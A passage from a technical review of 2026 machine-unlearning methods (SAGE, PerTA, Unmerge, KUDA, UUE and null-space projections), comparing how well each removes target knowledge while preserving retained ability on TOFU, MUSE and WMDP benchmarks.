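Another simple alternative is to stop the source run earlier, since retained ability kept falling after forgetting had levelled off. Wang and colleagues added early stopping to gradient ascent with a KL penalty in a test that removed 5 per cent of the authors. Retention after mixing rose from 0.721 to 0.793, and the forget score fell from 0.095 to 0.023. A shorter or better-tuned run might therefore have avoided some of the damage that SAGE repaired. Tuning can matter a great deal. RMU left a retained score of zero before mixing in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, but between 0.83 and 0.99 for the largest Llama in those by Zhang and colleagues.

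### Tests that are still missing

Extraction strength counts only exact wording, but Wang and colleagues also measured it on paraphrased answers. After they removed 1 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B with GradDiff and mixed the weights, the score on the original answers fell from 0.804 before unlearning to 0.029. The score on paraphrased answers fell from 0.400 to 0.186, so nearly half of it remained. SAGE's results do not include a score on paraphrased answers.

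SAGE's tests also leave out relearning and the rounding of weights to fewer bits, although OpenUnlearning supports tests of both. SAGE deliberately moves the weights back towards the original model in many directions, which might make the forgotten answers easier to recover by fine-tuning. Rounding might erase small changes to individual weights, which could matter for an update that the filter has shrunk. A large enough α could offset this, so an experiment is needed to tell whether rounding matters.

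Most of the evidence for retention comes from text that resembles the calibration sample. On TOFU, the sample and the main retention score both come from questions about the same set of invented authors, written in the same style. Model utility also includes questions about real authors and world facts, but it combines them with the rest in one average, which rose by only 0.014. Wang and colleagues kept 400 retained questions out of unlearning and used them for evaluation, because a developer can't train on everything the model should keep. A similar test for SAGE would need questions that differ from the calibration sample in subject and form, including harmless questions close to the forget set, like those that exposed knowledge holes.

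Zhang and colleagues also tested SAGE together with GU and GRU, two methods that correct each training step. They report no error bars, so gains of 0.01 or 0.02 are hard to interpret. The ablations cover two source methods on one small model and one forget set. No independent replication or later comparison appears to have been published by early December 2026.

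## Other corrections of a finished update: PerTA and Unmerge

SAGE filters the update from an unlearning run. Two other methods from 2026, PerTA and Unmerge, need no unlearning run. They take a weight difference from ordinary training and subtract part of it from the model.

### Task arithmetic and why it forgets too much

Both methods build on task arithmetic, which treats the difference between two versions of a model's weights as something a developer can add or subtract. To unlearn, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set alone, computes how its weights changed, and subtracts this change from the model that has to forget:

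W_new = W_full − V, where V = W_forget − W₀

W₀ is the model's weights before it learned either set, W_forget is its weights after it learned only the forget set, and W_full is its weights after it learned both. Researchers call V a task vector. The source update here is −V, which a developer could also pass through SAGE's filter.

The method works fairly well on image models. *NegMerge* (Kim, Han and Choe, 2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels. Subtracting the best task vector for each of eight image datasets cut CLIP's average accuracy on them from 48.1 to 23.6 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet, the retain set, fell only from 63.3 to 60.6 per cent.

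The damage is much worse on TOFU. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) used task arithmetic to remove 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the invented authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On average, extraction strength fell from 0.726 to 0.059 on the forget set, but also from 0.737 to 0.207 on the retain set. The model still did well on questions about real authors and world facts, so the damage was mainly to its knowledge of the other invented authors, who most resemble the forgotten ones.

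Fine-tuning on a few invented authors probably also teaches the model the style and shared phrases of TOFU's answers, and subtracting V removes these too. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 parameters with the largest values in −V and found that the subtraction moved most of them in the direction that raises the loss on retained text.

NegMerge, which Kim and colleagues first posted in 2024, tries to refine V by fine-tuning 10 to 30 copies of the model with different training settings. It keeps an entry only if its sign is the same across all the copies, averages the entries it keeps, and sets the rest to zero. On the smallest CLIP model, this left 5 to 10 per cent of the entries. Accuracy on the eight datasets fell further, to 20.8 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy was almost unchanged at 60.4 per cent. But sign agreement shows only that fine-tuning on the forget set consistently moves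 a weight in one direction, and the same weight may also be important for retained text.

### PerTA: a separate weight for every parameter

PerTA (per-parameter task arithmetic), which Cai and colleagues released in January 2026, uses retained data to decide how much of each entry to subtract:

W_new = W_full − M ⊙ V

The symbol ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and M holds a number m between 0 and 1 for every parameter. To compute m, PerTA takes the gradients of the loss at W₀, g_f on the forget set and g_r on the retain set. There are two versions:

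m = |g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|) (PerTA-grad)

m = g_f² / (g_f² + g_r²) (PerTA-fisher)

A small constant in each formula prevents division by zero. A parameter that affects only the forget loss gets a weight near 1, and one that affects only the retained loss gets a weight near 0. Squaring pushes the weights further towards these extremes.

The second version is named after the diagonal Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each parameter. Strictly, the diagonal Fisher information averages the squared gradients of individual examples, whereas the formula squares the average gradient. If the retained examples' gradients for a parameter cancel out, the formula therefore treats that parameter as unimportant to retained text.

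In an example with two parameters, the task vector is (2, 2), the forget gradients are (−3, −1) and the retain gradients are (−1, −3). The gradients are negative, so each loss rises when a parameter falls. To first order, each loss rises by the sum, over both parameters, of the amount subtracted times the size of the gradient.

| Weights | Amount subtracted | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retained loss |
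|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 (plain task arithmetic) | (2, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| All 0.5 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| PerTA-grad: 0.75 and 0.25 | (1.5, 0.5) | 5 | 3 |
| PerTA-fisher: 0.9 and 0.1 | (1.8, 0.2) | 5.6 | 2.4 |

Neither formula uses the sign of the gradient. If the second retain gradient were +3, plain subtraction would lower the retained loss by 4. PerTA-grad would still use the weights 0.75 and 0.25, which would eliminate that improvement and three of the eight units of forgetting.

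### How much the separate weights add

The next table gives extraction strength for the 1-billion-parameter model, on the retain set and then on the forget set. Cai and colleagues also tried fourth powers, using |g|⁴ in place of |g|.

| Weights | 1% removed | 5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 (plain task arithmetic) | 0.358 / 0.081 | 0.148 / 0.049 | 0.114 / 0.046 |
| All 0.5 | 0.611 / 0.116 | 0.396 / 0.090 | 0.309 / 0.082 |
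| PerTA-grad | 0.551 / 0.075 | 0.310 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.071 |
| PerTA-fisher | 0.600 / 0.085 | 0.348 / 0.077 | 0.295 / 0.077 |
| Fourth powers | 0.650 / 0.094 | 0.420 / 0.092 | 0.354 / 0.088 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.751 / 0.069 | 0.746 / 0.063 | 0.746 / 0.059 |

With 1 per cent of the authors removed, the separate weights clearly help, since fourth powers beat the constant 0.5 on both scores. With 5 per cent removed, the constant alone raises retention from 0.148 to 0.396, and fourth powers raise it only to 0.420 at almost the same forget score. Most of the gain in retention on the larger forget sets therefore comes from subtracting less.

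PerTA has a clearer advantage on forget quality, TOFU's comparison of an unlearned model with a retrained one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the two models' relative probabilities for true and false answers on the forget set. A value above 0.05 means the test found no reliable difference between them. With 10 per cent removed, PerTA-grad scored about 0.08 and the constant 0.5 scored about 0.002.

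PerTA preserves retained knowledge better in larger models. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, PerTA-fisher had an average retained score of 0.613, compared with 0.304 for plain task arithmetic and 0.884 before unlearning. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 5 per cent of the authors removed, PerTA-grad lowered the retained score only from 0.992 to 0.882, but its forget score of 0.164 was more than twice the 0.074 of a model never trained on those authors.

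The best match with retraining came on MUSE's news articles, where PerTA-fisher scored 0.385 on knowledge of the forget set and 0.191 on verbatim recall, close to the retrained model's 0.328 and 0.202. On retained knowledge, it scored 0.464, compared with 0.555 for the original model and 0.023 for plain task arithmetic.

PerTA still retains far less on TOFU than the best runs with SAGE. With 10 per cent of the authors removed from the smallest Llama, WGA followed by SAGE had a retained score of 0.734, against 0.295 for PerTA-fisher. The two runs differ in the whole procedure, not only in the filter.

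Cai and colleagues also tested whether rounding the unlearned weights to lower precision brings back forgotten text, which SAGE's evaluation does not test. Rounding brought back only a little on the smallest model, where PerTA-grad's average forget score rose from 0.072 to 0.095.

### Unmerge: building the part to subtract from activations

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *UNMERGE*, released in September, do without fine-tuning on the forget set. They start from D = W_full − W₀, which is everything the model learned from the forget and retain sets together. Then they look for a part F to subtract, so that the remainder D − F behaves like an update learned from retained data alone. For each matrix, Unmerge minimises

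‖P_f(D − F)‖² + λ‖P_r F‖² + γ‖F‖²

Here P_f projects onto the main directions of the module inputs from the forget set, and P_r does the same for the retain set. The first term is small when the remainder barely responds to forget inputs. The second penalises subtracting anything along retained directions, and the third limits the size of F. The new weights are W_full − αF, where the developer chooses α.

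Unmerge also requires F to lie within the forget directions. Let the columns of Q be these directions, let the columns of R be the retained directions, and let C = QᵀR hold the overlaps between them. Setting the derivative to zero then gives

F = Q [(1 + γ)I + λCCᵀ]⁻¹ QᵀD

The forget span has a set of perpendicular directions along which the formula scales D independently. Along each direction, F contains a fraction 1/(1 + γ + λs²) of D, where s is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the retained span. With λ = 5 and γ = 0.5, the fraction is 67 per cent for a direction perpendicular to the retained span and 15 per cent for one that lies wholly within it. SAGE's factor 1/(1 + λσ²) has the same form, but s² never exceeds 1, so doubling the sample with similar text does not strengthen Unmerge's penalty.

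Tang and colleagues assume that D lies in the span of the inputs the module received during training, but not that the model learned the two sets separately. The span assumption holds for plain gradient steps, except that inputs drift as earlier layers change. The method also requires the forget set to occupy a few directions that retained data mostly does not share. Even the first term is only a proxy for retraining, because a retrained model still responds to features that forget and retained inputs have in common.

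### Tests on image classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from images. Tang and colleagues removed groups of five related classes, such as kinds of tree, from a 100-class image classifier. The table gives accuracy averaged over three such groups, measured on test images from all 100 classes, including the forgotten ones. Unmerge here takes its forget directions from a singular value decomposition.

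| Method | Forgotten classes (%) | Retained training images (%) | Test images, all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 |
| Unmerge | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 |

The penalty on retained directions is essential. Tang and colleagues combine the three accuracies into a score that equals 1 for a perfect match with retraining. On the tree classes, Unmerge scored 0.99 with the full objective but 0.48 with the first term alone, even after they chose a new α.

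Unmerge's remainder, D − αF, does not bring the weights any closer to those of a retrained model. All versions of Unmerge differed from the retrained model by 75 per cent of the update's size, as did the model before unlearning. Two retraining runs differed by 72 to 73 per cent. On forgotten images, the outputs of the best version, which finds forget directions with linear probes, were closer to the retrained model's (a divergence of 5.3) than those of three training-based methods (5.9 to 6.6). Another version was farther away, at 7.2.

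Unmerge fails when the forget set is only part of a class. A classifier retrained without half of the tree pictures recognised 70.6 per cent of that half and 99.9 per cent of the half that stayed. After Unmerge, the classifier recognised 72.1 per cent of the forgotten half and only 72.4 per cent of the half that stayed. This is the localised damage that Dolgova and Stich found in their couch experiment. The two halves show the same kinds of tree, so no input direction separates them. Tang and colleagues propose a score that measures separability before any edit, but it was 0.17 for both whole classes and these half-classes, so it did not predict the failure.

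### Unmerge on a language model

In the only test on a language model, Tang and colleagues removed 10 per cent of the TOFU authors from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With the ordinary forget directions, answers about forgotten and retained authors got worse together, because the overlap between the two sets of directions was about 0.9. They therefore deleted the 1,024 strongest retained directions from the forget inputs before computing the forget directions, and set λ to zero.

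To see what this changes, suppose the forget token is again (0.6, 0.8), the retained tokens are (10, 0) and (0, 1), and D = (2, 1). D contributes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0 to the forget token's output. The table shows two ways to remove all of this contribution.

| Forget direction | Amount subtracted | Output change for (10, 0) | Output change for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 1.6) | 12 | 1.6 |
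| (0, 1), after deleting the main retained direction | (0, 2.5) | 0 | 2.5 |

In the first row, the penalty λ could not help because, with only one forget direction, it shrinks the whole subtraction and α has to enlarge it again. Deleting the main retained direction beforehand changes the direction of the subtraction, but harms the rare token more. It also requires a larger α (64 in the Llama test), because little of D lies along the new direction.

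Cai and colleagues tested the same model on the same task, and both teams report identical scores before unlearning, so the results are comparable.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4 × 10⁻²⁷ | 0.666 |
| Retrained | 1 | 0.650 |
| Task arithmetic | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.551 |
| PerTA-grad | 0.02 | 0.649 |
| RMU | 0.09 | 0.633 |
| Unmerge | 0.13 | 0.630 |

Unmerge comes closest to the retrained model on the forget set, and PerTA keeps more utility. But Tang and colleagues used the retrained model, which a developer would not have, to tune Unmerge, and they ran RMU at its default settings. They used one random seed and did not report extraction strength on the retain set. Because λ was zero, the result is also evidence for a hard projection more than for the penalty that mattered so much for images.

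### What each method needs

| Method | Forget set | Retained data | Gradients | Earlier weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Examples to choose α | Forward passes on a sample | Only in the source run | Before unlearning |
| Task arithmetic | Fine-tuning | None to compute V | Yes | Before learning the forget set |
| NegMerge | Several fine-tuning runs | None to compute V | Yes | Before learning the forget set |
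| PerTA | Fine-tuning and a gradient | A gradient | Yes | Before learning the forget set |
| Unmerge | Forward passes | Forward passes | No | Before learning the forget set |

Unmerge collects its activations with forward passes, which only run the model on text and so take less memory than computing gradients. This took 43 seconds on the 3-billion-parameter model. PerTA took about 7 minutes to remove 10 per cent of the authors from the smallest Llama, and most of that time went to fine-tuning on the forget set. NPO with a retain loss took 23 minutes. PerTA gave similar results when its gradients were computed on only a fifth of the examples. As with SAGE, a developer can reuse Unmerge's retained statistics for later requests on the same model.

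The last column matters most in practice. On TOFU, researchers added the knowledge themselves, so they have the weights from before they added it. No such checkpoint exists for knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. Task arithmetic can instead fine-tune the current model on the forget set and subtract that change, as the MUSE benchmark does. Unmerge can set W₀ to zero, which makes D the model's entire weights. On the tree classes, with a new α, setting W₀ to zero barely changed one version's score, improved another's, and lowered the third's from 0.99 to 0.94. Using weights from a different pretraining run as W₀ ruined the model, with scores between 0.06 and 0.47. Tang and colleagues did not try either substitute on a language model.

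### What a weight for each parameter cannot express

PerTA can shrink each entry of an update, but it cannot change an entry's sign or move part of it to another input coordinate. This matters when retained text uses combinations of coordinates. Suppose a module has one output, the retained token is (1, 1), the forget token is (1, −1), and the update is (3, 1). The update changes the output by 4 for the retained token and by 2 for the forget token.

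A filter that works in activation directions can remove the part of the update along (1, 1), which is (2, 2). This leaves (1, −1), which doesn't change the retained output and still moves the forget output by 2. Weighting each entry between 0 and 1 can't do this, because both entries stay positive or become zero. The retained output moves by their sum and the forget output by their difference, so the retained output always changes at least as much. PerTA's formula would give both entries the same weight, because each token's gradient has the same size in both coordinates. It would therefore do no better than a uniformly weaker update.

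PerTA, however, can treat each output differently, and its gradients reflect whether moving an output affects the loss. SAGE's filter and the exact solution of Unmerge apply the same shrinkage to every output. Treating outputs differently can also matter. In the image tests, Tang and colleagues replaced the exact solution with an iterative solver stopped after 100 steps, which left large parts of the subtraction in place for a few outputs. For a classifier trained from scratch, with forget directions from a singular value decomposition, this version scored 0.96 on the tree classes, while the exact solution scored 0.65 even with its own tuning.

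## Training only in directions that retained text barely uses: KUDA and UUE

SAGE, PerTA and Unmerge work on a weight difference that training has already produced. A developer can instead restrict the unlearning run so that each step changes the weights only along input directions in which retained activations have little energy. Later steps can adapt to the restriction, as in the continual-learning filter of Zeng and colleagues.

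### From an exact null space to a threshold

The idea comes from knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model, such as who runs a company. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* takes it from AlphaEdit, a 2025 editing method that projects each edit into the null space of the knowledge to be preserved. For retained inputs X, the null space contains the directions orthogonal to every row of X. If every column of an update Δ lies in this space, XΔ = 0, so the module's outputs for those inputs do not change.

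Real activations rarely leave any direction completely unused. Suppose a matrix has 2,048 input coordinates and the retain sample consists of 500 questions with 20 tokens each. The sample then supplies 10,000 input vectors. Even if most of them lie close to a much smaller space, their small deviations from it give nearly every direction some energy.

Unlearning methods therefore use the near-null space, which contains the directions whose energy is below a threshold γ. Let P be the projector onto these directions, and permit only updates with Δ = PΔ. The retained response then has no terms from stronger directions, so

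‖XΔ‖² = Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖vᵢᵀΔ‖² ≤ γ‖Δ‖²

where the sum runs over the directions with σᵢ² < γ. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* derives this bound for its own method, UUE. It limits the retained response for an update of a given size, but it does not limit the size.

In the running example, any threshold between 1 and 100 allows changes only to the second entry of the update. To change the output for the forget token (0.6, 0.8) by 3.0, as the source update (1, 3) did, the new update must be (0, 3.75). Its retained response is 3.75² ≈ 14.1, compared with 109 for the source update. But a forget token of (0.995, 0.1), which lies almost along the main retained direction, would need an update of (0, 30) for the same change in output, and the retained response would be 900.

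### KUDA: turning forget representations away from where they were

*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines the projection with a new forgetting loss. It changes only the last matrix of the feed-forward block in a few neighbouring layers, because earlier research links these blocks to stored facts.

Fang and colleagues choose which layers to train by first adding noise to prompts about known facts so that the model can no longer complete them correctly. They then restore the original activation of one component at a time and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. In their ablations, this procedure selected layers 6 to 9. Training layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 instead did not remove the target knowledge effectively. The search takes two to three hours and is run only once per model.

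The forgetting loss compares the current and original activations for forget text at the last selected layer. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The loss is the average over forget examples of

−(2/β) log sigmoid(β(1 − c))

and it falls as c falls. Its slope with respect to c is 2(1 − sigmoid(β(1 − c))), so the constant β controls how long the pressure lasts. At c = 1 the slope is 1 for any β. By the time the activations are perpendicular, it is still 0.95 for β = 0.1 but only 0.24 for β = 2. A smaller β therefore forgets more and does more damage. A second loss penalises any movement of the activations for retained text.

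Before unlearning starts, KUDA runs retained text through the original model, averages xᵀx over the inputs to each selected matrix, and takes the singular value decomposition of the result. The directions with singular values below a threshold τ form the near-null space. At each training step, KUDA multiplies the gradient of the combined loss by the projector P onto this space before updating the weights. Because KUDA averages xᵀx, τ keeps the same meaning when more text of the same kind is added, unlike λ in SAGE.

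A developer tunes τ first, then β. With β at 0.1, they lower τ until a combined forgetting score drops below 0.9, then go back to a slightly larger τ. In one example, the score fell below 0.9 at τ = 0.001, so Fang and colleagues used 0.002. The developer then raises β to 1 or 2, which gives up some excess forgetting for better retention.

The next table gives knowledge scores on MUSE, measured by ROUGE in per cent. NPO and RMU both include a retain loss.

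| Model | News, forget set | News, retain set | Books, forget set | Books, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.4 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Retrained | 33.3 | 54.7 | 28.9 | 74.4 |
| NPO | 54.6 | 41.3 | 27.7 | 44.8 |
| RMU | 32.3 | 39.0 | 30.9 | 58.4 |
| KUDA | 0.3 | 53.1 | 26.7 | 62.0 |

On the news articles, KUDA kept nearly all of the retained knowledge, but its score of 0.3 on the forgotten articles is too low, since a model retrained without them still scores 33.3. On the books, KUDA came close to the retrained model's score on the forgotten text but lost five points of retained knowledge.

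On WMDP with the Zephyr model, KUDA and RMU performed almost equally. KUDA cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 63.8 to 29.9 per cent and on MMLU from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent, while RMU cut them to 29.2 and 56.9. The difference was much larger on the newer Qwen-3-8B, where MMLU accuracy fell from 73.0 to 68.9 per cent with KUDA and to 60.0 with RMU, even though KUDA removed more of the hazardous knowledge. Rounding the KUDA-trained model's weights to 8 or 4 bits did not noticeably restore that knowledge.

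### The projection helped one loss and hurt another

To separate the effect of the projection from that of the new loss, Fang and colleagues tested both losses with the projection and with the usual alternative, a weighted sum of forget and retain losses. For WMDP, they made the task harder by using harmless text on neighbouring subjects as the retain set. Each cell gives the forget score, which should be low, and then the retain score.

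| Test | Loss | Weighted sum | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | KUDA | 28.6 / 52.5 | 27.4 / 55.5 |
| WMDP | RMU | 28.2 / 51.9 | 27.5 / 51.2 |
| MUSE books | KUDA | 31.7 / 56.0 | 32.5 / 63.1 |
| MUSE books | RMU | 30.9 / 58.4 | 34.6 / 53.6 |

With KUDA's loss, the projection raised retention by 3.0 and 7.2 points at similar forgetting. With RMU's loss, it lowered retention in both tests and also weakened forgetting in the test on books. Adding a projection can therefore make some unlearning methods worse.

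Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to RMU's use of the same squared distance for forgetting and retention, which makes the two gradients conflict. During training, they measured angles between the gradients of mostly 90 to 120 degrees for RMU and about 90 for KUDA. The bound above suggests another possible reason. RMU trains the activations toward one particular random vector, whereas any change of direction satisfies KUDA's objective. If the projector leaves only a small part of each forget input, reaching a fixed distant target takes a large update, and the bound on the response to retained inputs grows with the size of the update.

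The choice of optimiser can also weaken the protection. In *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) point out that Adam rescales each coordinate of a gradient separately, so its step may leave the allowed directions even when the gradient has been projected onto them. Suppose the retained token is (1, 2) and the projected gradient is (2, −1). A step along this gradient leaves the token's output unchanged, because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0. But Adam's first step has nearly the same size in every coordinate, so it moves the weights along (1, −1) and changes the output by −1 times the step size, because 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1. To keep the guarantee, a developer has to project the final step, including any weight decay.

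### UUE: solving for the update directly

UUE, short for untargeted unlearning via null-space-guided editing, avoids this problem because it computes its update from a formula. It leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a square matrix, called an adapter, after the feed-forward block in several middle layers. Each adapter starts as the identity, so at first it has no effect. The main version of UUE can change every entry of the adapter. A variant, UUE-L, restricts the change to a low-rank matrix and trains it step by step.

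Let h be the feed-forward output for a forget token, written as a row. UUE first uses gradient descent to find a shift δ that makes the original answer more likely when added to h. The sum a = h + δ favours the answer, so UUE takes the opposite point, −a, as its target. With the forget tokens' vectors h as the rows of H and their vectors a as the rows of A, the change E in the adapter minimises

‖H(I + E) + A‖² + λ‖E‖², subject to E = PE

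where P again projects onto the near-null space of retained text. The solution is

E = −(PHᵀHP + λI)⁻¹ PHᵀ(H + A)

For a single forget token, this simplifies to a new output of

h(I + E) = h − s(h + a), where s = ‖hP‖² / (‖hP‖² + λ)

The output moves a fraction s of the way from h to −a. With λ = 0.01, a token whose permitted part has a squared length of 0.09 moves 90 per cent of the way, and one with a squared length of 0.0001 moves only 1 per cent. If hP is zero, so is s. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* states that if the projector maps every representation in the forget set to zero, no permitted update can change them.

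The formula also shows that the projection restricts which inputs trigger a change, but not what the output can change to. If λ is small enough, the output for a token with a short permitted part can still move most of the way to −a. This requires a large E, which makes a larger retained response possible.

On TOFU, UUE removed 5 per cent of the authors from Llama-2-7B. ROUGE on the forget set fell from 0.973 to 0.482, compared with 0.398 for a retrained model, and ROUGE on the retain set fell from 0.982 to 0.889. Forget quality was 4 × 10⁻⁸, so a statistical test could still easily distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one. On the smaller Phi-1.5B model, ROUGE on the retain set fell only from 0.929 to 0.912, but some answers to forget questions were incoherent, including one that broke off after "With his literature, Nikol Nikolae".

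To test the projection, the UUE team replaced P with the identity matrix, which permits updates in every direction, and unlearned 1 per cent of the authors from Phi-1.5B. Model utility and retained ROUGE dropped substantially for both UUE and UUE-L. Forget quality, which measures how closely the model matches a retrained one, also fell.

The loss mattered here too. Keeping the projection but replacing the target −a with a loss that only pushes outputs away from a raised forget ROUGE from 0.318 to 0.710. The threshold γ mattered much less. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, lowered forget ROUGE from 0.332 to 0.315 and retained ROUGE from 0.923 to 0.908.

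UUE sums the energies over tokens, whereas KUDA averages them, so in UUE a larger retain sample rules out more directions at the same γ. This makes another UUE test harder to interpret, in which retention fell after most of the Wikipedia passages were removed from the sample. The smaller sample covered less knowledge, but if γ stayed fixed, the projector also permitted more directions, and either change could have reduced retention.

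Because the edit sits in a separate adapter, deleting the adapter restores the original model. This lets the developer reverse the unlearning, but anyone else who has the files can reverse it too. The developer can merge the adapter into the weights before releasing them, since (xW)U = x(WU). Nullify, another method, does not change the weights. It applies a projector while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can leave the projector out.

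### How much room retained text leaves

Any near-null method needs enough free directions. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, measured how many remain when the retained text is very close to the target. The retained text consists of harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one on the same subject. Ronchetti protects as many of the strongest directions as are needed to hold 95 per cent of the energy, rather than using a fixed threshold, and permits changes in the rest.

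With 100 harmless questions and four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the protected directions took up on average 9.5 per cent of the input dimensions in attention output matrices and 6.3 per cent in the down-projections, the feed-forward matrices that KUDA edits. This left more than 90 per cent of the dimensions in both available for training.

However, the protected share of dimensions grows with the sample. In the activations entering the feed-forward blocks, it rose from 4.0 per cent with 10 questions to 16.0 per cent with 100 and 26.6 per cent with 500. Preserving 99 per cent of the energy with 500 questions required protecting 59 per cent of the dimensions. Whether an update in the free dimensions can cause forgetting also depends on whether hazardous text uses them, which their number does not indicate.

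To find out, Ronchetti ran the unlearning itself, with a projector built from 2,076 harmless questions. The runs trained the attention output matrices in the last quarter of each model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which writes an update as the product of two thin matrices. Ronchetti places the projector in front of them, so that

Δ = PAB

for trainable matrices A and B. Whatever the optimiser does to A and B, the update stays in the permitted directions. The training raised the loss on hazardous cybersecurity text, with a cap to prevent collapse. The table gives the results in per cent.

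| Model | Hazardous multiple-choice questions | MMLU | Hazardous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 | 30.6 → 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 | 22.5 → 3.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 | 98.8 → 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 | 78.0 → 66.9 |

Three of the models kept almost all of the hazardous knowledge that the multiple-choice test measures. Granite lost much of it, but its general ability fell even further. Gemma, Qwen and Granite refused more hazardous requests after training, while SmolLM almost never refused before or after. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals they could already produce and leaves the underlying facts in place.

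On Qwen, the same training lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 48.2 per cent with the projector and to 47.3 per cent without it. The projection alone therefore does not explain the failure. The choice of late attention layers, or training that was too weak, may explain most of it. The tests do not show whether stronger unlearning would fit into the space that harmless neighbouring text leaves free.

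The evidence that harmless abilities survived is also weak. All four models still answered at least 99.8 per cent of the harmless test questions, but this score measures whether a model complies, not whether its answer is right. On Qwen, training without the projector also left the score unchanged.

### A projector does not replace the retain loss

*Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of update but also trains the model to give a safe reply to each forget question, written by an outside language model. Training makes this reply more likely and the original answer less likely, while a retain loss preserves other answers.

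Their ablation measures how much each part contributes. The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained to forget 5 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors.

| Version | Retained ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without the projection | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.297 | 0.000 |

All three versions brought extraction strength on the forget set to zero. The projection adds 0.06 to retained ROUGE and 0.07 to utility, but the retain loss adds far more. One reason may be that Ju and colleagues estimate the protected directions from a single vector per example and compute at most 128 directions per matrix. On TOFU, that vector comes from the last token of the question, so the projector can miss directions that the model uses while it writes the answer. Ronchetti estimates the protected directions from every token of the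 sample. Like SAGE's filter, a fixed projector also doesn't account for shifts in a layer's input that come from earlier layers.

KUDA, UUE and the method of Ju and colleagues have all been tested on WMDP's biology questions using Zephyr, with RMU as a common baseline. The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU | RMU in the same tests: biology / MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
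| KUDA | 63.8 → 29.9 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 29.2 / 56.9 |
| UUE | 64.5 → 37.0 | 60.8 → 48.7 | 40.9 / 42.4 |
| Ju and colleagues | 63.6 → 27.3 | 57.7 → 56.5 | 24.7 / 23.0 |

RMU kept nearly all of the model's MMLU score in one team's experiments and reduced it to the level of random guessing in another's. Part of the gap comes from differences in the tests. The UUE team focused on MMLU subjects close to the hazardous ones, and Ju and colleagues unlearned biology separately from cybersecurity. Even so, an advantage over RMU in any one of these papers may reflect how well the team tuned RMU.

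### Restricting outputs, and protecting earlier deletions

*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (Xiao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) restricts how an update changes outputs, whereas KUDA's projection limits which inputs cause any change. Its method, ReGLU, adds a soft penalty to the training loss when a LoRA update AB moves outputs along the main directions of retained outputs. A retained token's output may still change, but mostly in directions that retained outputs seldom use.

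ReGLU also chooses where training starts. For the outputs of each matrix, Xiao and colleagues compute C_f and C_r, the average products of pairs of output coordinates on forget and retained text. They start the LoRA update in the top eigenvectors of

(1 − b)C_f − bC_r

which are directions with much forget energy and little retained energy. The constant b sets the balance, and 0.3 worked best.

To compare methods fairly, Xiao and colleagues considered only models that kept at least 95 per cent of their original MMLU score. Among these, GradDiff with ordinary LoRA lowered average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.6 to 47.7 per cent. The special starting point alone lowered it to 39.9 per cent, the output penalty alone to 40.4, and both together to 35.1. Even 35.1 per cent is well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

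A projector can also protect earlier deletions from later ones. When deletion requests arrive one after another, a new run may restore forgotten text or push its loss further than necessary, which harms other abilities. Belieni and colleagues store the main input directions of each forget set after its run and project later updates away from them. The method needs no copy of the deleted text.

Belieni and colleagues removed ten TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama in five requests of two authors each. Plain gradient ascent reduced model utility from 0.599 to 0.159, but with the projection it fell only to 0.461. Forgetting was weaker with the projection (a forget ROUGE of 0.34, compared with 0.17 without it), though the lower score came from a model that had lost most of its abilities. After NPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, utility was 0.571 with the projection and 0.456 without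 it, and the forget ROUGE was again higher with the projection.

The limit that Zeng and colleagues noted for new tasks also applies to deletion requests. Belieni and colleagues store up to 256 directions per layer for each request, so eight requests that each use all 256 would leave no directions free for training in a layer with 2,048 inputs. The layer can become useless even sooner for a new request that resembles earlier ones, because the inputs for which its output needs to change may already lie in the protected directions. Storing fewer directions postpones this but lets later training alter the effects of earlier deletions.

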